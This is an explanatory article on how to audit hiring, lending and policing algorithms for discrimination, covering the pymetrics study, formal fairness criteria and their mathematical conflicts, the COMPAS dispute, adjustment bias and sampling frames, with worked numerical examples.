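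Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of applications from Black applicants and 58.3 per cent from white applicants. The ratio is 0.90, well above the 0.80 that the four-fifths rule requires. The company's researchers had earlier published similar totals and found nothing that called for scrutiny.

However, the federal guidelines apply to selection for each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the calculation for each position. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 (10.62 per cent) met both conditions.

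Those positions attracted a disproportionate share of applications. Black applicants sent them 25.87 per cent of their applications, or nearly 40,000, and 30.70 per cent of Black applicants applied to at least one. (The researchers' summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, gives 26 per cent as the share of applicants, but in the paper it is the share of applications.) Adverse impact against Asian applicants appeared in 5.32 per cent of positions, which received 14.74 per cent of Asian applicants' applications. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the rate of the most selected group in each of these positions, about 41,000 more applications would have gone forward.

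Adverse impact against Black applicants also varied by occupation, appearing in 16.7 per cent of the computing and mathematical positions and 3.1 per cent of the sales positions. The same company built all these models from much the same games and said it tested them all before deployment.

Applicants' prospects also depended on which other employers used pymetrics. Among people who applied to ten positions, the models recommended rejecting 4 per cent from all ten, more than if their recommendations had been independent. This was partly because the company reused a person's game results for 330 days, so one unlucky session could count against an applicant at several employers. Examining any one model would not reveal this problem, because it arises from many employers using the same vendor.

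### How pooling hides a disparity

Stanford HAI illustrates the effect of pooling with a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects most of them for finance jobs. Suppose that 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each:

| Job | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.0 |
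| Finance | 20 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.4 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.0 |

The totals are equal, even though the finance jobs show a severe disparity against Black applicants and the warehouse jobs show one against white applicants. The ratio for white applicants in the warehouse jobs is 50/80 = 0.625. The warehouse's high selection rate does not help a Black applicant who wants to work in finance.

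Pooling results across jobs can also hide a disparity that runs the same way in every job. Suppose an employer accepts 80 per cent of white applicants and 60 per cent of Black applicants for one job, and 40 and 30 per cent for a more selective job. In both, the Black acceptance rate is 0.75 times the white rate. Of 200 Black applicants, 150 apply for the first job and 50 for the second. Of 200 white applicants, 50 apply for the first and 150 for the second. The employer accepts 105 Black applicants and 100 white applicants. The pooled acceptance rate is slightly higher for Black applicants only because more of them applied for the less selective job.

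In the pymetrics data, large gaps in a minority of positions were more likely diluted by smaller gaps in the rest than cancelled out by opposite gaps, as happened in the warehouse and finance example. If opposite gaps had cancelled out, many positions should have shown adverse impact against white applicants, but only four did. Dilution can hide a large gap even when no job favours Black applicants. For example, if nine jobs select half of each group and a tenth selects 20 per cent of Black and 50 per cent of white applicants, with equal numbers applying to each job, the pooled ratio is 0.94.

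Grouping similar jobs did not solve the problem. When Bommasani and colleagues combined positions by broad occupation, the ratio for Black applicants fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering. They recommend that auditors measure each position separately, and note that New York City's guidance for vendors appears to merge data from different jobs and employers.

### How both studies can be right

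The audit of pymetrics found that the company ran its fairness test as described and that models passed it on the bias set. The later study instead measured the models' recommendations for actual applicants.

The gap between the two could have several causes. The applicants for an engineering job at one company are not a random sample of everyone who has played the games, so a model could pass on the bias set and fail among those applicants. Chance may also have helped some models pass. The software searched through many models and used the bias set to choose among them, so the chosen model may have suited that set of players better than it would suit others. Finally, the later study covered four years and all kinds of clients, including any who had asked for changes to the standard process.

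Neither study shows how much each of these contributed. In its testing guide, the company told staff to calculate ratios separately for each position and location, so it did not endorse pooling. But Bommasani and colleagues do not report whether the company's later checks caught any of the 82 positions.

The study by Bommasani and colleagues also had no record of race for about 60 per cent of applicants. Pymetrics had told the auditors that more than 75 per cent of players completed its survey, but employers could decide whether the company was allowed to ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they have undercounted adverse impact, partly because they could not test positions where few people stated their race. That is plausible for the total, but the true ratio for any single position could be higher or lower than the measured one if the people who answered differed from those who did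 not.

The study also had to assume a pass mark. It treated a score above 0.5 as a recommendation, as pymetrics does in its own publications, but some clients sorted applicants into three or five bands. An employer that interviewed only the top band would have had different selection rates. Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection, which is reasonable when the average position attracted 2,404 applications, but their data do not show whom employers interviewed or hired.

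Neither study tested whether the games measure abilities that the jobs require. The auditors said that this was outside their expertise as computer scientists. *A Silicon Valley love triangle* (Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury, 2022) proposes audits that would address this question by making explicit the assumptions that justify using a tool. The question matters because adverse impact can be lawful if the employer shows that the procedure is valid for the job. Bommasani and colleagues also could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served employers equally well. The 10.62 per cent of tested positions therefore call for scrutiny, but employers may not have broken the law in all of them.

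### Kim's reply to Kroll

The legal scholar Pauline Kim made the general argument nine years before the pymetrics data came out. Her *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) replied to Kroll and colleagues that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory results, because the causes of bias often lie outside the code.

Kim describes three reasons a hiring program might rate women as poor prospects. Its builders might have measured job performance by physical strength when dexterity matters more. The performance ratings it learned from might come from biased supervisors. Or women might really produce less in some workplaces because they get less mentoring or face sexual harassment. Someone who examined the training objective might notice the first mistake. In the third case, the records could be accurate and the program blind to sex, and examining both would not reveal the harassment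 or lack of mentoring.

Kroll and colleagues suggested that a hiring program should sometimes recommend candidates it expects to do badly, and learn from how they perform. Kim replies that this works only if the measure of performance is fair. If supervisors underrate women, every extra woman the program recommends adds an unfair rating to its data. The employer would also have to hide from supervisors which recruits the program had picked at random, because knowing this might affect their ratings. Kim concludes that someone has to audit the actual results by race and sex.

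Kroll and colleagues doubted such audits, arguing that comparing inputs with outputs is the least powerful way to examine software and may not reveal why groups fare differently. They also inferred from *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that the law might bar an organisation from correcting an algorithm after an audit found a disparity. In that case, the city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because almost all the promotions would have gone to white candidates, and the Supreme Court ruled that this was itself racial discrimination.

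Kim reads the case more narrowly. The city had announced the exam in advance, and it took away the firefighters' results after they had studied for it. An employer that changes its algorithm for future applicants takes nothing away from anyone. Kim cites a later case in which a federal appeals court let the Buffalo police adopt a new promotion exam and held that this would be lawful even if the city partly wanted more racially balanced results. If Kim is right, an employer can act on an audit's findings.

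Kim and Kroll and colleagues disagree less on the main question than their exchange suggests. Kim agrees that an audit of results cannot pinpoint the cause of a disparity, and that it is far better to design a system from the start not to discriminate. Kroll and colleagues accept that blindness to traits such as ethnicity does not guarantee fairness. They describe a social network that treats an unusual name as a sign of a fake account. This works well for users of European descent, who mostly share a small stock of names, but it wrongly flags many Native American users, whose cultures value unique names. The rule does not use ethnicity, and the network could make it fairer by doing so. They also write that fairness "often must be reviewed ex post", or after the decisions.

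Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* examined early audits of hiring tools and concluded that auditing alone would not produce accountability. Similarly, Kim now argues that fair algorithmic decisions will require broader regulatory oversight as well as discrimination law, according to The Regulatory Review's *Governing Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026).

### What design evidence still adds

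A proof about a program's design can rule out some wrongs that an audit of its results might miss. Suppose a program takes points off Black applicants only if they also have a foreign degree and a gap in employment. A sample of several thousand decisions might include two or three such people, too few to detect the penalty. A proof that a program ignores race would rule out such a penalty for every applicant.

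Design evidence also makes audits of results easier to interpret. If a lender moved its cut-off from 600 to 680 mid-year, the impact ratio for the year would mix the effects of two rules. An auditor unaware of the change could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the rule now in force. Kroll and colleagues present their methods partly as a way to ensure that evidence exists for later oversight. They urge programmers to write software that courts and other reviewers can check afterwards, because laws are often too vague to turn into a complete specification in advance.

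The pymetrics models always gave the same score to the same game data, so researchers studying the company's results could ask it to run past applicants through models for jobs those applicants had never applied for. They obtained results for 939 people on 495 models, a set of comparisons that no experiment with human recruiters could produce. Even the least successful person would have received recommendations from 52 of the models.

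An auditor could use the same method to help the lender calculate the impact ratio before adopting the new rule. The auditor would run last year's applicants through the program with a cut-off of 620. This would require the exact program and the scores and race of real applicants, and the result would hold for next year only if similar people applied.

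## What counts as a fair outcome

An impact ratio compares how often a lender approves people from different groups, but it doesn't measure whether those people repay. A lender with a low ratio might answer that it approves reliable borrowers from every group equally often, or that the borrowers it approves repay equally often. These are different claims, and both can be false even when the impact ratio is a perfect 1. Computer scientists have defined each one exactly, and the definition determines what records are needed to check it.

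### Comparing groups

*Demographic parity*, also called statistical parity, requires the same approval rate in every group:

*P(approved | group 1) = P(approved | group 2)*

The vertical bar means "among", so each side is the share of a group that the lender approves. When the two sides are equal, the impact ratio is 1. A verifier needs to know only each applicant's group and the lender's decision. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) say in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that this is why many legal and professional frameworks rely on the criterion.

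Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that demographic parity permits some unfair decisions and rules out some accurate ones. A lender could satisfy it by approving the same percentage of each group, even if it chose carefully in one group and at random in the other. If the groups repay at different rates, a lender that approved everyone who would repay and no one else would violate it.

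They propose *equalized odds*, which takes repayment into account:

*P(approved | would repay, group 1) = P(approved | would repay, group 2)*

*P(approved | would default, group 1) = P(approved | would default, group 2)*

The first line compares *true positive rates*, the share of good borrowers whom the lender approves. The second compares *false positive rates*, the share of bad borrowers whom it approves. A weaker criterion, *equal opportunity*, requires only the first line to hold. To check equalized odds, a verifier needs the true label for every applicant, but applicants the lender refused have no label because they never had a loan to repay. If those labels existed, eight counts would be enough: approvals and refusals, among people who would and would not repay, in each of two groups.

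*Predictive parity* reverses the condition:

*P(would repay | approved, group 1) = P(would repay | approved, group 2)*

Each side is a *positive predictive value*, the share of approved applicants who repay. Comparing the two sides requires knowing only whether approved applicants repaid, so a lender can do it from its own accounts once the loans have ended.

For a score, the matching criterion is *calibration*, which means that among people with the same score, the same share of each group repays. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that a calibrated score can still fail predictive parity at a particular cut-off. If most approved applicants in one group score just above the cut-off and most in the other score far above it, the second group will repay more often.

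### Comparing individuals

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, compare pairs of people instead of groups. Their principle, *individual fairness*, is that a system should treat similar people similarly. Some systems involve chance, so write *M(x)* for applicant *x*'s chances of approval and refusal. For every two applicants, the criterion requires:

*D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)*

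Here *d* is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the two applicants differ in ways that matter to this decision, and *D* is the difference between their chances of approval. If *d* is 0.1 and one applicant has a 70 per cent chance of approval, the other's chance must be between 60 and 80 per cent.

If *d* is zero whenever two applications differ only in the race box, individual fairness requires blindness. But it also requires much more, and most ordinary cut-offs violate it. With a cut-off of 600, an applicant who scores 599 is certain to be rejected and one who scores 601 is certain to be approved. The rule is fair to them only if they are completely different according to *d*.

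A verifier needs an agreed measure *d*, but not labels or records of group membership. Dwork and colleagues call finding this measure one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They suggest that a regulator might impose a measure or a civil rights organisation might propose one, and that it should be public and open to revision.

Even then, *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that sampling cannot guarantee the property for every pair of people. A sample of 1,000 applicants contains 499,500 pairs, and the population contains far more.

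| Criterion | What has to match | What a verifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Approval rates | Everyone's group and decision |
| Equalized odds | Approval rates among people who would repay, and among people who would default | Everyone's group, decision and true label |
| Predictive parity | Repayment rates among approved applicants | Everyone's group and decision, and the labels of those approved |
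| Individual fairness | The chances of similar applicants | An agreed measure of similarity, and each applicant's chances |

### A lender that cannot satisfy everyone

Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and that 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second would repay. The lender's program approves 80 per cent of the people in each group who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would default.

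| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 20 |
| Would repay, and approved | 40 | 16 |
| Would default, and approved | 10 | 16 |
| Approved in total | 50 | 32 |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 80% | 50% |

The program satisfies equalized odds. It fails demographic parity, with an impact ratio of 32/50 = 0.64, and it fails predictive parity, because 80 per cent of approved applicants repay in one group and 50 per cent in the other.

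The lender could achieve predictive parity by being stricter with the second group. If it still approved the 16 good borrowers but only four of the 80 bad ones, 80 per cent of approved applicants would repay in both groups. But the false positive rate would be 20 per cent in the first group and 5 per cent in the second, and the impact ratio would fall to 20/50 = 0.4.

To achieve demographic parity without changing anything for the first group, the lender would have to approve 50 people from the second. Only 20 people in that group would repay, so at least 30 of the 50 would default.

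If two groups of equal size contain 50 and 20 good borrowers, a lender with perfect foresight could satisfy both demographic parity and predictive parity by approving 20 good borrowers from each. This would violate equalized odds, because the lender would reject 30 of the good borrowers in the first group and none in the second.

### Why the criteria conflict

These conflicts follow from the base rates. If a group's base rate is *p*, its approval rate is:

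*approval rate = p × true positive rate + (1 − p) × false positive rate*

When both groups have the same true and false positive rates, subtracting one group's approval rate from the other's gives:

*gap in approval rates = (p₁ − p₂) × (true positive rate − false positive rate)*

In the example, the gap is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, the difference between 50 and 32 per cent. It disappears only if the base rates are equal or if the lender approves good and bad borrowers equally often. Bargh and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with an imaginary bank that preselects 30 per cent of good borrowers and 30 per cent of bad borrowers in each of two age groups. The bank satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds, but it picks good borrowers no better than a random draw would.

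Chouldechova gives an identity that links error rates to predictive values. Write FPR for the false positive rate, PPV for the positive predictive value, and FNR for the *false negative rate*, the share of good borrowers whom the lender refuses. Then in any group:

*FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)*

By the definition of PPV, the ratio of bad to good borrowers among those approved is (1 − PPV)/PPV. By the definitions of the error rates, it is also (1 − *p*)FPR divided by *p*(1 − FNR). Setting the two expressions equal and solving for FPR gives the identity.

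With a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, the identity gives an FPR of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 for the first group and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for the second. These are the stricter lender's rates. If PPV and FNR are equal across groups but base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ. A lender can avoid this only by approving no bad borrowers, which makes both false positive rates zero.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that estimate probabilities. They consider three conditions:

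1. Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of, say, 0.7, 70 per cent repay.
2. Balance for the positive class: people who would repay have the same average score in both groups.
3. Balance for the negative class: people who would default have the same average score in both groups.

Their theorem states that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction.

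Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate *p*. Let *y* be the average score of people who would repay and *z* the average score of people who would default. Then *p = py + (1 − p)z*, so *z = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p)*. For base rates of 50 and 20 per cent, this gives *z = 1 − y* in one group and *z = (1 − y)/4* in the other. The balance conditions require the same *y* and *z* in both groups, so the only solution is *y* = 1 and *z* = 0, which means everyone who would repay scores 1 and everyone who would default scores 0.

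Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem applies whether a loan officer or a program produces the scores.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) extends the problem to any finite list of criteria, each comparing the groups in one respect. As long as the groups' data differ at all, the groups can match on every listed criterion and still differ on another. For example, a score could give two groups equal selection rates at cut-offs of 500, 600 and 700 but very different rates at 650. Unlike the other results, this one holds even when base rates are equal.

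Under the theorem, any difference between the groups' data counts as potential unfairness, including differences that nobody would think matter to a loan. The theorem is therefore less damaging than it may sound to a lender's claim that it meets one named criterion. But it does undermine the inference that an algorithm is unbiased because it passed every test on the list.

### The COMPAS dispute

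In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for American courts. In records from Broward County, Florida, it found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the scores satisfied predictive parity, meaning that among defendants rated high-risk, similar shares of Black and white defendants went on to reoffend.

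Both were right about the records. Here, a false positive is a person rated high-risk who does not reoffend, and a false negative is a person not rated high-risk who does. In the first version of her paper, Chouldechova (2016) reports false positive rates of 45 per cent for Black defendants and 23 per cent for white defendants, and false negative rates of 28 and 48 per cent. The base rates, meaning the share of each group who reoffended, were 51 and 39 per cent. These figures imply that about 62 per cent of Black defendants rated high-risk reoffended, as did about 59 per cent of white defendants rated high-risk.

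Because the base rates were so far apart, any score that satisfied predictive parity had to have unequal error rates. Some critics thought ProPublica had set the cut-off for "high risk" too low, but Chouldechova found that the error rates also differed substantially at the higher cut-off they preferred.

The gap can cause harm even when it has an explanation. If judges jailed everyone rated high-risk and released everyone else, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would be about twice as likely as white defendants to go to jail.

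How a score is used can help decide which criterion matters. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false positive rates for detention, because each false positive is a person detained who would not have offended. For a screening test that leads only to a second look, it suggests that equal false negative rates may matter more. A doctor who reads a clinical score against a single threshold needs the score to be calibrated. These suggestions are sensible, but a victim of crime might care more about false negatives than a defendant would, and the theorems cannot settle whose interests should count for more.

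Reporting only one measure can hide the choice of measure. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) makes this point and cites a hiring study in which researchers resampled the data to equalise base rates. The results looked equal on traditional measures, but a disparity of about 10 per cent remained when the researchers used data from an audit study.

### When adjusting for qualifications misleads

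Even the eight counts are not enough to establish why two groups fare differently. Hardt and colleagues demonstrate this with two scenarios, which can be pictured as two lenders. The first lender's score combines an applicant's financial record with the language the applicant speaks at home. Language is a close proxy for race, but among people of the same race it is unrelated to repayment. The second lender's score is the applicant's income, which in this scenario alone affects the chance of repayment.

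Hardt and colleagues choose the numbers so that race, score and repayment have exactly the same joint distribution in both cases. Any test that uses only those three variables must produce the same result for both lenders, although the first seems to be profiling by race and the second does not. Telling them apart requires knowing what the inputs mean and deciding which of them a lender may use.

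Auditors often try to deal with this by comparing people with the same qualifications, which can make a disparity disappear. Suppose the lender in the earlier example never tried to predict repayment, and that the 50 and 20 people are those with a good payment history. The lender approves 80 per cent of applicants with a good history and 20 per cent of the rest, in both groups. The overall approval rates are still 50 and 32 per cent, but applicants with similar histories have the same approval rate in both groups. An auditor whose data lacked payment histories might wrongly conclude that the lender treated similar applicants differently, an error statisticians call *omitted-variable bias*.

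Adjustment can also reveal a disparity. If more people in the second group have a good history, the two groups can have equal approval rates overall even though members of the second are approved less often than people in the first with similar histories. Pooling two jobs can likewise hide a disparity present in both.

Adjusting for everything on record can also mislead, as *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) explains. In 1955 the Duke Power Company began to require a high-school diploma for promotion, which excluded many of its Black employees. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court found that the diploma had little to do with performance in the jobs, so adjusting for it could hide the requirement's unfair effect.

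Suppose that 60 per cent of white workers and 20 per cent of Black workers at such a company have diplomas, and that it promotes everyone with a diploma and no one else. The impact ratio is 0.33. But if an auditor adjusts for diplomas, the gap disappears, because the company treats workers with the same diploma status alike, whatever their race. The adjustment has removed the disparity that the workers were complaining about. Ian Ayres, who ran the car-bargaining experiment, calls this *included-variable bias*.

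A test for bias can mislead whether or not it adjusts for certain factors, such as zip code. Zip code may carry real information about an applicant's risk, in which case leaving it out could create a false disparity. But it may also stand in for race, so adjusting for it could hide a real disparity. Adjusting for neighbourhood would have made redlining, the practice of denying mortgages in minority neighbourhoods, look fair.

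### Comparing success rates

The economist Gary Becker proposed looking at how decisions turn out, which avoids having to choose factors. If approved Black borrowers repay more often than approved white borrowers, the lender may be holding Black applicants to a higher standard. This comparison is in effect a test of predictive parity.

Jung and colleagues show how a test that compares approved borrowers' repayment rates can wrongly suggest discrimination. Suppose that white applicants have either a 95 or a 50 per cent chance of repaying, and Black applicants either a 99 or a 50 per cent chance. A lender approves everyone whose chance is at least 90 per cent. Approved white borrowers repay 95 per cent of the time and approved Black borrowers 99 per cent, so the test suggests that Black applicants were held to a higher standard, although the lender used the same cut-off for everyone. The test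 compares group averages, but a double standard would show in how the lender treats people close to the cut-off. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) describes this as a well-known limitation of a test that is still one of the most popular for detecting discrimination.

Jung and colleagues propose another method for decisions that have a clear, measurable aim:

1. Use all the available information, including race, to estimate each person's risk.
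2. Compare decisions about people of different races who have the same estimated risk.
3. Calculate how much the result could change if the decision-makers had relied on something missing from the data.

A factor such as a diploma then counts only as far as it helps to predict the result that matters.

They tried the method on 2.2 million stops of pedestrians by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they have stopped if they think the person has a weapon, so the aim is clear and the records show whether they found one. They frisked 44 per cent of the white people they stopped, 57 per cent of the Black people and 58 per cent of the Hispanic people. The size of the disparity depended on the adjustment:

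| Adjustment | Odds of a frisk for Black and Hispanic people, relative to white people |
|---|---|
| None | About 1.7 times |
| Nearly everything officers recorded before the frisk | About 1.2 times |
| Estimated risk of carrying a weapon | About 2 times |

(The odds are the chance of a frisk divided by the chance of no frisk.)

Adjusting for everything hid much of the disparity because it included reasons officers had recorded, such as "furtive movements", that were related to race but did little to predict whether someone had a weapon. Adjusting for risk increased the disparity because the white people stopped were more likely to be carrying a weapon. The estimated likelihood was 2.7 per cent for white people, 1.5 per cent for Black people and 1.7 per cent for Hispanic people.

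The disparity remained when Jung and colleagues allowed for a hidden factor that tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. It also remained when they adjusted for location, in case the police had reason to frisk more people in some areas, although the figure for Hispanic people fell from 1.9 to 1.6.

The method still relies on a judgement that the chance of finding a weapon is what should justify a frisk. Officers frisked Hispanic people more often than Black people when that chance was low, and less often when it was high. Even an auditor who accepts the judgement must therefore decide how much weight to give each level of risk before saying which group appears worse off overall.

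### Declaring what a fair city looks like

Location is especially difficult to judge. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. A flood insurer has good reason to charge more in places with heavy rainfall, but a lender that marks people down for living in a poor neighbourhood is using geography as a proxy for disadvantage.

They propose an audit in six steps for decisions about people in different places:

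1. The regulator, with experts and the people affected, declares which qualifications make two people comparable.
2. The regulator declares how much a fair system's decisions may vary from place to place.
3. The auditor maps where the protected group lives and removes the effect of location from the recorded qualifications, without using the decisions.
4. The auditor measures the disparity between comparable people, including the uncertainty in the measurement.
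5. The auditor compares that disparity with what a fair system would produce in the same city.
6. The auditor reports the verdict along with the declarations behind it.

The measure in the fourth step uses pairs of people with similar qualifications. A pair counts against the system if the person from the area with more members of the protected group gets the worse decision. Chance will produce some such pairs, so even a fair system scores above zero. The auditor simulates the city's decisions many times under the declared rules of fairness to find out how high a fair system would score, and flags the real system if its score is among the highest 5 per cent.

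Jafta and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated cities where they knew which systems were fair. In some of the fair cities, bad decisions clustered in certain areas for legitimate reasons, such as a weak local job market. These areas sometimes overlapped by chance with those where the protected group lived.

The audit flagged 15.9 per cent of the fair systems when it used a declaration that a fair system's decisions could depend only on qualifications. It flagged 5.3 per cent, close to the intended 5, when it used the true pattern of legitimate variation. The decisions were the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the declaration.

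Larger samples made the mistake more common. In a separate run, the audit that allowed only for qualifications flagged 11.0 per cent of fair systems in cities of 400 people, 16.4 per cent in cities of 800 and 21.4 per cent in cities of 1,600. When the audit used the true pattern, the figure stayed near 5 per cent. The declared pattern was a false description of a fair city, and more data made the audit more likely to detect the mismatch and report it as unfairness in the system.

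An auditor who accepts too much variation as legitimate can miss discrimination. The auditor represents local variation with a grid of smooth bumps, and a finer grid allows more local patterns. With a three-by-three grid, the audit flagged 4.4 per cent of fair systems and 46.6 per cent of unfair ones. With a five-by-five grid, it flagged 3.2 per cent of fair systems but only 14.6 per cent of unfair ones, because the audit counted much of the discrimination as ordinary local variation.

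A single threshold for every city does not avoid the problem. Jafta and colleagues describe a fair city that scored 0.0468 and an unfair one that scored 0.0405. Their threshold of 0.0441, calculated from fair cities without clustering, would have misclassified both. Comparing each city with simulations of itself classified both correctly.

These figures come from simulations, most of which assume that the auditor knows exactly where the protected group lives and how qualified everyone is. In a more realistic simulation, where the auditor had to estimate both, the audit caught only 22.4 per cent of unfair systems. Jafta and colleagues therefore accept that passing the audit is weak evidence of fairness.

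### Can evidence settle a question of values?

Someone could object that evidence cannot show that an outcome is fair, because fairness depends on a value judgement. If the lender in the example says that its errors are equal and a critic says that its approval rates are not, more records will not settle the disagreement. Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one definition over another, and Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

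People can disagree about which criterion of fairness to use, but once they have chosen one, whether a system meets it is a question of fact. An auditor can't test a lender's claim to be fair unless the claim specifies a criterion. For example, the lender might claim that among next year's applicants who would repay, its approval rates for two groups will differ by no more than five percentage points. Records could support or refute that claim, even for people who think that five points is too many or that this criterion, known as equal opportunity, is the wrong standard.

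The order matters because a lender that looks at its results first can usually find some criterion it has met, and a critic can usually find one it has not. Jafta and colleagues compare their declarations to the registration of a clinical trial, in which researchers state what they will measure before they see the results.

Evidence can also show whether a conflict of values is real. Bargh and colleagues recommend comparing groups' base rates before relying on demographic parity, because its conflict with equalized odds depends on how much those rates differ. Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, test whether an organisation could make an algorithm fairer without making it less accurate. The analyst first specifies how to measure fairness and accuracy, then splits the data at random. The analyst uses one part to look for a better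 algorithm and the other to check whether the improvement is statistically significant. Because a single split could mislead by chance, the analyst repeats the split and test several times and reports the median result. This also makes it harder to get a desired result by rerunning the test.

When the test was applied to an algorithm that a hospital used to choose patients for an intensive care programme, it showed that the algorithm could have been much fairer with no loss of accuracy. A hospital that defended the disparity as necessary for accuracy would have been factually wrong, however it weighed fairness against accuracy.

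A criterion fixed in advance can still be a poor one. A lender that chooses its own could use last year's figures to pick one it will pass easily. Jafta and colleagues' protocol reduces this risk by having the regulator choose. It also requires the auditor to report what the verdict would have been under slightly stricter and looser criteria, so that readers can see how much the verdict depends on the choice.

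## Which decisions belong in the sample

A lender's claim that it approves two groups at equal rates covers a particular set of decisions, such as every mortgage application it decided last year. An auditor who cannot examine them all has to take a sample. The sample is *representative* for the claim if every decision the claim covers had a known, nonzero chance of being selected.

Decisions need not all have the same chance of entering the sample. Suppose the lender decided 9,000 applications online and 1,000 in its branches, and the auditor draws 100 at random from each to get enough branch cases. The lender approved 70 of the online cases and 40 of the branch cases. The approval rate in the sample is 55 per cent, but each online case represents 90 applications and each branch case only 10, so the estimated rate for the whole year is (70 × 90 + 40 × 10)/10,000, or 67 per cent. The auditor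 can make this correction only because the chances are known. If the lender also took applications by telephone and kept them in a file the auditor never saw, those applications had no chance of entering the sample, and weighting cannot correct for their absence.

### The list and what it leaves out

To draw cases at random, an auditor needs a list to draw from, which statisticians call a *sampling frame*. A hiring tool may have several. The vendor's log holds every application the tool graded. The employer's records may also include applicants a recruiter rejected before the tool graded them. Neither includes people who gave up halfway through the form. An auditor can use the vendor's log to support a claim about the tool's grades, but not about the employer's hiring.

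The entries on the list also have to match the claim. Someone who applied for ten jobs appears ten times in a list of applications but once in a list of applicants. If the claim is about each job, each job needs its own sample, because a disparity in one job may not show up in the pooled figures.

Auditors often have no such list and fall back on records kept for another purpose. Complaints are the most obvious source, but they don't show how many people the tool assessed. If 40 women and 10 men complain about a tool, it may treat women worse, or more women may have applied, or women may have been more willing to complain. Few complaints don't show that a tool is fair either, because rejected applicants rarely find out how anyone else fared.

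Public bodies that wait for incidents have the same problem. Riksrevisionen (2026), the Swedish national audit office, examined how seven state agencies guard against ethnic discrimination in their decisions about individuals. It found their work ineffective and mostly reactive, and weakest in looking for risks beforehand. Regeringen, the Swedish government, agreed that this creates a clear risk that discrimination will go undetected, and noted that agencies are unsure which methods they can use to look for it.

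People who volunteer their records for an outside audit may not be representative, because they may be the ones with a grievance or the ones comfortable with the technology. Adding more volunteers will narrow the margin of error around the wrong figure, because the extra volunteers are likely to differ from everyone else in the same way.

Calculating a selection rate requires data on the applicants an employer or lender refused as well as those it accepted. Records of accepted applicants alone are enough for narrower questions, such as whether approved borrowers in two groups repay equally often.

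A firm that picks the files itself can choose flattering ones, but it can also distort the sample by accident. Staff who must produce 200 complete files will probably take those that are easy to find. If disputed cases tend to have missing papers, the auditor will see too few of those cases.

### How earlier screening changes a disparity

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and half of each group are strong candidates. A grading tool passes 80 per cent of the strong men and 40 per cent of the weak men, but 60 per cent of the strong women and 20 per cent of the weak women. Among equally good candidates, it passes women 20 percentage points less often than men.

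Now suppose that a recruiter reads the applications first and forwards all the men but only the strong women. The impact ratio depends on which decisions the auditor counts:

| Decisions counted | Men passed | Women passed | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's, if everyone reached it | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 |
| The tool's, among people the recruiter forwarded | 60 of 100 | 30 of 50 | 1.00 |
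| The recruiter's and the tool's together | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.50 |

A vendor who audited its own log would find equal outcomes for women and men, even though the tool penalises women. The recruiter holds women to a stricter standard, so the women who reach the tool are stronger on average than the men, and this happens to cancel the penalty. If the employer dropped the recruiter's screen to make hiring fairer, the tool's ratio would fall to 0.67 even though the tool hadn't changed.

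*Testing discrimination in practice* describes hiring as a series of small decisions about sourcing, screening, interviewing, selection and evaluation, each with its own parts. An auditor with records from one stage can test a claim about that stage, but needs records of everyone who entered the first stage to test a claim about hiring as a whole.

### Random checks in Sweden

Welfare agencies that look for errors or fraud have a severe version of this problem, because they learn whether a claim contained a mistake only if they investigate it. If a model chooses whom to investigate, the agency's records cover only the people the model flagged, so the agency can't tell from them how many mistakes the model missed or whether the groups it flagged most actually made more mistakes.

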